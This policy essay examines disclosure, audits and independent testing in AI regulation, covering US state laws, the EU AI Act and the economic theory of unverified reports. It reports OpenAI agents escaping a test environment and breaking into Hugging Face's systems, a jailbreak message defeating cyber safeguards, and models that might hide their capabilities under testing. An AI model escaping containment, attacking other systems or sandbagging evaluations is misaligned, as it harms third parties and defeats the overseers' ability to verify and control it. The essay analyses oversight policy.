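# Disclosure, audits and independent testing in the regulation of AI

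## Why AI regulators depend on what companies tell them

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by making companies report on themselves. A company that trains a very capable model has to publish documents about its safety practices, tell an agency how much computing power the training took, or both. Officials often have no colleague who could test the model to check whether these statements are true. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions in twenty jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two.

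### A claim that an official has to judge

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, a first for the company. OpenAI's own rules for handling severe risks tied that rating to extra safeguards against a model that deceives its makers or sabotages their research. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex did not need these safeguards because they apply only when high cyber capability is combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over extended periods, and its tests had shown no such autonomy. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests, which measure something related.

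The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The state attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would not say whether it was investigating.

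An official in that office would find that half of the dispute needs only a careful reader. Do OpenAI's rules demand the safeguards for every model with the High rating, or only for autonomous ones? OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, and a lawyer can form a view on it from the published text. This counts in favour of publication duties, since the Midas Project built its accusation on what OpenAI had published. The other half is a matter of fact, whether GPT-5.3-Codex can work alone for long stretches, and reading won't settle it. To check that, the official would need:

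- The model itself, in the version that OpenAI released. This is less obvious than it sounds. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the model's safeguards, but they did so on earlier models, between December 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI thought the difference unlikely to matter much.
- The test, with its pass mark and the reason for thinking that a proxy predicts the real thing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which came out of an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety argument, asks developers to state why they believe a given test carries over to real use, and where that inference stops.
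- The raw results. A summary score hides how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, one of several sources of uncertainty that *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) wants researchers to declare.
- Skilled people, of more than one kind. When the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, prepared *Required Evaluations* (2024), the AI company Hugging Face told it that the costs of an evaluation come from technical, legal and social expertise, from preparing data and from computing.
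- Computing power, because testing whether a model can work for days means running it for days, many times over.
- The legal right to ask for all this, and some penalty for refusing.

Two public bodies did have part of what is on the list. OpenAI gave early access to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) and to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In about ten hours, UK AISI wrote a single message that defeated the safeguards on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, given up to 200 tries at each. CAISI assessed the model's cyber skill and saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. If anything, that observation counts against OpenAI's claim about autonomy, although progress on a long cyber task set up by experts does not prove that a model can work independently. OpenAI gave both bodies access voluntarily,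 and neither answers to California.

### Disclosure, evaluation and audit

*Disclosure* is a duty on a company to publish, or to give a regulator, information about its own models and safety practices. Such a duty often leads a company to produce a *safety framework*, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and the Codex dispute centered on that document's wording.

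*Compute reporting* is a much narrower duty. The company tells a regulator when its *training compute* passes a set threshold, or how large it is. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers also use the figure to decide whom to regulate. A *frontier model* is, loosely, one at or near the highest current capability. California's statute defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as the National Law Review explains in *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A compute figure gives a regulator a reason to examine a model but very little information about what it does, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, recommends supplementing compute thresholds with evidence about behaviour and governance.

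An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Either the company or an outsider may run it. In an *audit*, an outside party checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and reports its conclusion. The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would also require auditors to have deep access to non-public information, on the grounds that public material seldom reveals the conditions of a test or whether the company softened an unwelcome result. Some governments may give this work to an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or approves to check AI companies against a standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that an IVO's verdict would hold only for the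 uses and conditions it examined.

People confuse disclosure, audits and independent testing, and the confusion has consequences. The Codex system card is long, technical and in places unflattering to OpenAI, but it is not an audit, because OpenAI picked most of the tests, ran them, and wrote the conclusion.

An audit of procedures does not test the model. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's internal safety group met, looked at the proxy results and signed off as the framework prescribes, even if the model had a great deal of autonomy. A test of the model, in turn, can miss a failure by the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had called the environment isolated, but a letter from several states complained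 that the company had failed to confirm this (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Measuring the model's skill at answering questions would not have revealed such a failure. The incident also shows that a company can report something false without intending to deceive.

The last confusion is between the right to test and the ability to test. *Evaluator capacity* means the staff, methods, computing power, access and legal authority needed to test a company's claims without relying on the company. Legislators can grant the authority by passing a law, but the rest takes money and time. California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce AI laws that the legislature had already passed, according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. A useful measure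 of the effect of capacity is the *detection probability*, the chance that a check finds a false claim or a breach when there is one. An office with full legal powers but nobody who can run a model has a detection probability close to zero for anything that does not appear in documents.

### Why companies know so much more

Economists call it *information asymmetry* when one side of a relationship knows something that matters to the other side and is hard for it to find out. A used-car seller, for example, knows which cars break down. An AI developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Information asymmetry exists in all regulated industries, but several features of AI make it unusually large.

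Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator has few cases to compare, and nearly everyone with first-hand experience works for one of these companies or recently did. Civil-service pay scales cannot match the salaries and share awards the companies offer, so a government that wants to hire such people has to rely on their sense of public duty or take them on loan.

Developers keep their methods secret, partly for good reasons. They protect trade secrets, and they withhold some details that an attacker could use to defeat a safeguard or build a weapon. Requiring companies to publish everything would create new dangers. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that trusted outsiders should see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. They also expect the share of important information that stays private to grow, partly because companies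 may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use.

Models also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model, the software around it or the uses it permits. If an agency takes six months to examine a model, the company may well have replaced it by the time the agency reports.

A further difficulty looks like information asymmetry but needs a different remedy, because the company lacks the information too. OpenAI had no good test of long-range autonomy to share with California, so an order to disclose more would have produced more proxy scores. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes much further, arguing that as systems become more capable, the obstacle shifts from secrecy, which disclosure can remove, to overseers' inability to judge what they see. It also argues that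 no regulatory redesign will give AI inspectors an equivalent of counting centrifuges at a nuclear site. That seems too strong as a general verdict, since UK AISI needed about ten hours to establish something definite and important about GPT-5.3-Codex. The claim fits better where a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, or where, as with autonomy, nobody has a good way to measure the capability.

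### Three things "oversight" can mean

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper, separated giving regulators "visibility" into AI development from making companies comply with safety standards. Visibility is worth dividing further, because a regulator may know that a model exists without knowing whether the company's account of it is true. The three aims are then to learn which models exist, to check what companies say about them, and to make companies comply with safety standards.

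The most basic thing regulators need to know is which AI models exist. They can learn about a model on public sale without the company's help, through user complaints, researchers' analyses and competitors' scrutiny, but they have almost no such sources for a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how officials need facts about a company's training compute and its models' capabilities to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until they have shown that it does. A duty to register or to report compute solves this problem, at least for companies that obey it, but does not show whether their safety claims are true.

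Checking whether a company's claims are true requires an evaluation or audit by someone able to do it well. Even when a regulator succeeds at this, it may not change anything. UK AISI showed that its message got past the Codex safeguards, but OpenAI still decided what to do about it.

To change what a company does, a regulator needs legal power, such as fines, orders or the authority to stop a release. A regulator can have this power and still know little about the company, as California's later dealings with OpenAI show. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) relays a Politico report that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the state's AI disclosure rules, and that OpenAI itself revealed its part in it. At the end of September the attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (*Attorney General Bonta Serves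 Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, California Department of Justice, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His complaint says that OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, The Vanguard USA). His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least eighty times in testing, and that the full scope is unknown because the company has not answered detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

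OpenAI disputes this account. It told the Associated Press, for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet tested the allegations. If the state's account is right, the state knows roughly how many incidents there were because OpenAI told it, and it is asking a judge to order changes without being able to tell how serious most of the incidents were.

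### The questions and the evidence

Can laws that rely on self-reporting achieve any of these aims when the regulator has no one who can check the reports? How can governments combine disclosure, audits and their own testing? And what changes when the regulated companies have most of the expertise, so the regulator has to borrow it from them?

No single body of evidence answers all three questions. The text of a law establishes who must tell what to whom, but not whether anyone reads the disclosures. Economists can work out in theory what a company or a paid auditor gains by misrepresenting the facts, but their results depend on the assumptions and rarely include the size of the effect. Experiments in other industries do measure effects, sometimes very well, but in settings such as factories, where an inspector knows what to measure and how. The record of AI reporting and audits covers the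 right industry, but it is short and the companies wrote much of it. Government testing shows what skilled outsiders can find when they have access, mostly to models that companies chose to share. Aviation and banking offer decades of experience with regulators who relied on the firms they supervised. Investigators have studied the disasters far more closely than the uneventful years, however, so those histories are better evidence of how such an arrangement fails than of how often it does.

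## What the current laws require, and who checks it

SB 53, the California law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first of three similar state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York and Illinois kept close to its definitions, thresholds and structure, and that Illinois added a compulsory outside audit. Advocates had pushed for the same requirement in California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but neither final law included it. The European Union instead gave a public authority the power to test models itself.

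### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (law firm client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect a year after SB 53. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the final New York bill, *S.8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), is a good guide to both.

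A company becomes a *frontier developer* when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model). Most duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers can be fined for breaking the reporting rules. A frontier developer with less revenue must still report a serious incident, but New York's law sets no fine if it fails to do so.

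A large developer's main obligation is to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to deal with ten subjects, among them:

- how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and what it does then
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model
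- how it handles risks from models that it uses internally, including a model that gets around oversight.

The company must review the framework every year and publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Legislators chose the subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides what counts as a dangerous capability, which tests to run and what score is too high. Breaking the framework is an offence, which makes the company's promises enforceable, but a company can limit its duties by promising less.

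A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which can be zero. A system card that contains the same information satisfies the duty, so the laws will mostly produce documents like the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

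Some information goes only to the government. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis of the bill from the California Legislature (2025), and gives them 15 days to do so. In New York, a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a *critical safety incident* has happened. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the government a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries give officials limited information about models that outsiders cannot buy.

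California's law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Losing control of a model, tampering with its weights or stealing them counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only outside a test meant to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was physically harmed, as far as public reports show. That leaves only the deception clause, and a company can dispute whether it applies, which probably explains why the break-in fell outside California's disclosure rules. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same gap.

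Officials in both states must review the incident reports they receive, but the RAISE Act does not entitle New York's officials to examine a company's records on site, commission an audit or test a model. The Act does create an office within the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The companies fund the office in proportionate shares, so its budget need not come from general state funds. The office can also write rules, and the legislature suggested some, such as requiring companies to provide information after an incident or to send the office their safety frameworks, which it otherwise has to read on their websites. An active office could use such rules to learn considerably more than the Act guarantees, but the information would still come from the companies.

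The RAISE Act also sets up a register, but it collects little information. A large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to do so. The statement has to identify only the company, its addresses, its significant owners and three people to contact, not the company's models or their training compute. All three state laws use a compute threshold to decide whom they cover, but none requires a company to report its training compute. The laws therefore do little to help regulators learn which models exist, the most basic aim of oversight, unless a company releases a model or the New York office uses its powers to ask.

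Each state's attorney general enforces its law by suing. The maximum civil penalty in California is $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

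Companies also break these laws by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless they made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. In a case like the Codex one, if California showed that the model could in fact work alone for long periods, OpenAI could reply that it had run the best proxy tests it had and believed the results. The state would then need to show that the belief was unreasonable, which takes much the same expertise as testing the model.

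California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks or violations. This gives the state one source of information that the companies don't control, since an employee may know that a published claim is wrong. The RAISE Act has no such section. Protecting these employees is a cheap way to make up for a shortage of inspectors, but it depends on someone deciding to come forward.

### Illinois and the compulsory audit

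Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also maintain a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

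The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. To qualify, an audit firm must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The rules don't cover whether a firm may sell the developer other services, how long it may keep the same client, or whether an employee of the developer may move to the auditor and review the work of former colleagues. Illinois doesn't license auditors, and the Act doesn't provide for anyone to repeat or inspect their work.

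An auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These limits are reasonable for documents that would help a thief or an attacker, but the auditor may leave with sparse working papers, which would give anyone checking the audit later little evidence to examine.

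The Act can be read as requiring auditors to check the model itself or only the company's paperwork. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency, describe material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. A cautious firm could do all of this from documents and interviews. But the same section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a more ambitious firm could argue that it needs access to the model to test whether the company's claims are true before it can certify compliance. Because the developer picks the firm, the cautious reading seems more likely to prevail unless professional standards or pressure from the attorney general lead firms to test the model.

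The developer receives the auditor's full report and must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act again allows the developer to redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify its redactions.

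The Act requires an audit but gives the state no right to read all of it. A later clause exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests. The drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps through an investigation or a lawsuit, but they created no duty to hand it over. This is odd, because the usual argument for audits is that a trusted outsider can see what the public can't. Under the Act that outsider is a private firm, and the government's access is closer to the public's.

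Even so, the audit will give Illinois officials a signed statement from an outsider describing what the company did, where it departed from its own framework and what the auditor looked at. A material deviation in that report is nearly enough for a case, because failure to follow the framework is punishable by the same penalties as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties. But the company writes the standard it is audited against, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether that standard is good enough.

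The rest of SB 315 follows the template, with some additions. Developers must make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. They must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising safety concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. Incident reports are due within 72 hours.

### California's auditors without a compulsory audit

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about auditors, neither of which requires AI developers to hire one. SB 813 became chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, and its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, announced the signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Institute for Law and AI wrongly states in an essay that SB 813 failed. The companion bill, AB 1405, became chapter 178 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

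Under AB 1405, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The law's independence rules are much more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must turn down a job if any financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Its reports must state their limitations, and it must keep them and the supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can investigate violations, remove a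 firm from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813, whose final text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), adds a voluntary higher tier for auditors, the independent verification organization (IVO). To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods, that it has skilled staff, and that it is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It may charge those companies market rates, but not fees that depend on the verdict. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help draw up the criteria. The industry will therefore help set the standards for its own auditors, although competitors have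 some reason to keep one another honest.

Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any change in its funding or governance that bears on its independence. The statute does not require the report to include what the IVO found at any company, so California will learn little about those findings unless companies choose to share them.

A company's reason to hire an IVO is mainly that the audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets a standard under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to a judge or jury as evidence of care, but it does not give the developer immunity. The audit's exact weight is uncertain, as Mondaq notes, and no court has yet had to decide it. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

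Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an order to speed up their implementation. He wrote in the recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that he had acted at a time when AI agents were working to defeat security protocols, sometimes together. The order moves the deadline for IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also requires the agency to have the register of auditors ready by 1 December 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports.

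Newsom also gave state agencies until 16 November 2026 to recommend, after consulting national experts, whether the legislature should go further. The four ideas on the list, in the account of Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026), were to:

- place an IVO inside each frontier company's labs, for regular audits and evaluations
- have the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to a standard that an IVO considers adequate
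- require an emergency shutdown mechanism for frontier models, with an IVO testing whether it works
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to take in losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

The order imposes none of these measures on companies, and a governor could not do so without the legislature. But the list appears to consist of measures that SB 53 lacks. Connecticut is piloting the IVO model on a smaller scale.

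The two largest experiments with private AI auditors are in Illinois and California. For the next two years or so, Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, but no agency will have approved those auditors. California will approve auditors during that time, but hiring one will be voluntary.

### The European Union's power to test

The EU AI Act applies to *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strictest duties concern models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 52 requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. This compute reporting can alert officials to a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

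Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including a record of the computing resources they used for training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most of these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

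The Act describes these duties in broad terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a report that sets out the risk assessment and explains why they consider the risk acceptable. In the American states, companies publish most of the comparable material on a website in summary form, and no agency has to read it.

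Under the Code, signatories should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception effectively recognizes that there may not be enough evaluators. The Code's incident rules go further than the state laws. Signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit that description much more easily than California's.

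Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements with fines. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, including the results of a company's own tests. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may request access through an application programming interface (API, the connection software uses to send requests to a model) or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a company to comply or to reduce a risk, and can have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

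Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission can impose the fine itself, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice, whereas an American attorney general has to persuade a judge first. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request, or denying access to a model.

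If the Codex dispute arose in the EU, an official who doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy could ask for the proxy tests and their raw results. If the official found them inadequate, that last ground would allow the official to require access to the model. The company could not settle the matter by saying it was confident. But Article 92 does not supply the evaluator capacity to use that access well.

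### Washington's voluntary arrangements

Random Lengths News wrote in late September 2026 that the United States had no federal law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and that President Trump had rejected calls for new regulation. The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by departing from it. Executive Order 14409 binds the executive branch, but a president generally needs authority from an existing statute to compel private companies. Congress could grant that authority through the FRONTIER Act, but the bill gives agencies no powers until it becomes law.

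The states have prepared for a federal law in different ways. New York's office may let a company follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, as long as the company sends the office a copy. Illinois goes further and would treat compliance with a designated federal standard as compliance with the state Act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, although Congress could override the state laws altogether.

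### Reports, private auditors and public testing

The table sets the main regimes side by side. It leaves out the federal measures and Connecticut's pilot.

| Regime | What companies report, and to whom | Who must check it | May a public body test the model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | No | $1 million per violation |
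| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same, with incidents and summaries going to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The office reviews incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | The same, with incidents going to the emergency agency and the attorney general, plus a redacted audit report | The agency and the attorney general review incident reports; a private auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, checks compliance | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
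| California AB 1405 and SB 813 (signed 9 September 2026) | Auditors and IVOs describe themselves and their methods to the Government Operations Agency | A registered auditor or IVO, if a company hires one | No | For auditors, removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| EU AI Act (fines since 2 August 2026) | Notice of compute above 10^25 FLOP, documentation on request and serious incidents, to the Commission | The AI Office; under the Code, usually external evaluators too | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

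Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, states collect reports from developers. An attorney general can also investigate under general powers, as California's subpoena to OpenAI shows, but a subpoena yields only documents and testimony, and it relies on the company to search its own files. Illinois requires private audits, while California's 2026 laws make them voluntary. A news report on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website calls the two California bills the infrastructure for a "voluntary third-party review system". Of the regimes in the table, only the EU's gives a public body the right to test a model without the developer's consent. CAISI tests models only when developers agree, and the states that can fine the companies have no right to test their models.

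## What economic theory predicts about unverified reports and paid auditors

Since the 1970s, economists have analysed situations in which one side has to rely on the other's reports, usually those of salesmen, borrowers or taxpayers. Their predictions range from complete honesty to no useful information, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the reader of a report can check.

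### Why a company might reveal everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or stay silent, but a lie would be caught, because anyone can open the box after the sale and count. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. So every seller with any apples does best to state the number, even a monopolist with few apples.

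Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and suggested that it could describe a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator. If it held for AI, a law against lying would be nearly enough, because officials could treat every missing test result as a bad one, and companies would publish all but the worst results to avoid suspicion.

The argument fails if lies are hard to expose, as they usually are for an official with nobody who can run the model. It also has weaknesses even when companies never lie. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", and he called this assumption extreme. An official can't easily verify it when the statement comes from a company that runs hundreds of internal tests. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts, and found that the seller may present the most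 favourable ones. If a company has 200 test results and an official can study ten, the official sees the best ten. A sceptical official will assume that the other 190 were no better than the worst of those ten, but won't learn how much worse they were.

The company may also not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news. Suppose that 50 of every 100 models are dangerous and that companies publish only good news. If tests give a clear answer 80% of the time, 40 companies publish and 60 stay silent, and 50 of the silent ones (83%) have a dangerous model. If tests give a clear answer only 20% of the time, 90 companies stay silent and 56% of them have a dangerous model. Silence is then almost worthless as evidence, because an official with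 no information would have guessed 50%. OpenAI's claim about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex was close to this second case, because the company had only proxy tests for autonomy.

### When nobody can check

In Grossman and Milgrom's theory a speaker can withhold facts but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an approach that goes back to Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They studied what economists now call *cheap talk*, statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot verify. They found that the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that reports become more informative as the two sides' interests come closer together. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission*, repaired an error in one proof, but the theorem stands.)

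A simple example shows why the reports are so coarse. Suppose a model's danger is somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger, while the company always wants them 0.1 less strict. The company can't credibly report the exact figure, because the regulator knows it would understate the danger. The most informative credible system has two messages, "low" for any danger below 0.7 and "high" for anything above. The regulator responds to "low" with a strictness of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the average danger in each range. A company whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is midway between the two responses, so it has no preference. Companies with less dangerous models prefer to say "low" and those with more dangerous models prefer to say "high", so no company gains by lying. If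 the company wanted rules 0.25 less strict instead of 0.1, the regulator would learn nothing from its reports.

In law, an AI company's safety report is more than cheap talk, because the states and the EU can punish false statements. In practice, this depends on how easy the statement is to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and an outside evaluator can deny having taken part in a test, so Grossman's reasoning works fairly well for such claims. A claim that a model can't work alone for long periods is much closer to cheap talk if nobody in the enforcement office could disprove it.

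Grossman also considered warranties, which sellers can offer when checking quality costs too much. Buyers who can't judge quality treat all sellers alike, so a good seller gains nothing from being good. A warranty can solve this if buyers can observe a later event, such as a breakdown, that happens more often with bad products. A seller of unreliable cars can't afford to promise free repairs at the price a seller of reliable ones can. The equivalent for AI would be a company accepting liability for the harm its models cause. This could work for frequent, moderate harms, but it works less well for catastrophes, which may not happen while the company is profiting from the model and could cost more than the company owns.

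### Paying for occasional checks

Regulators can usually find out the truth, but only at a price. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, modelled an investor who pays for a project whose return only the borrower can see. An audit costs money but always reveals the true return. The best contract with fixed rules for auditing looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a set amount, and an audit takes place only if the borrower says that the project did badly and it can't pay in full. A borrower that says it can pay in full doesn't need to be audited, because it gains nothing by claiming this falsely.

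For AI, this suggests that regulators should focus on checking statements that reduce a company's obligations. In the Codex dispute, an official had little reason to doubt the "High" cyber rating, which brought OpenAI extra duties, but good reason to check the claim about autonomy, which excused the company from some duties.

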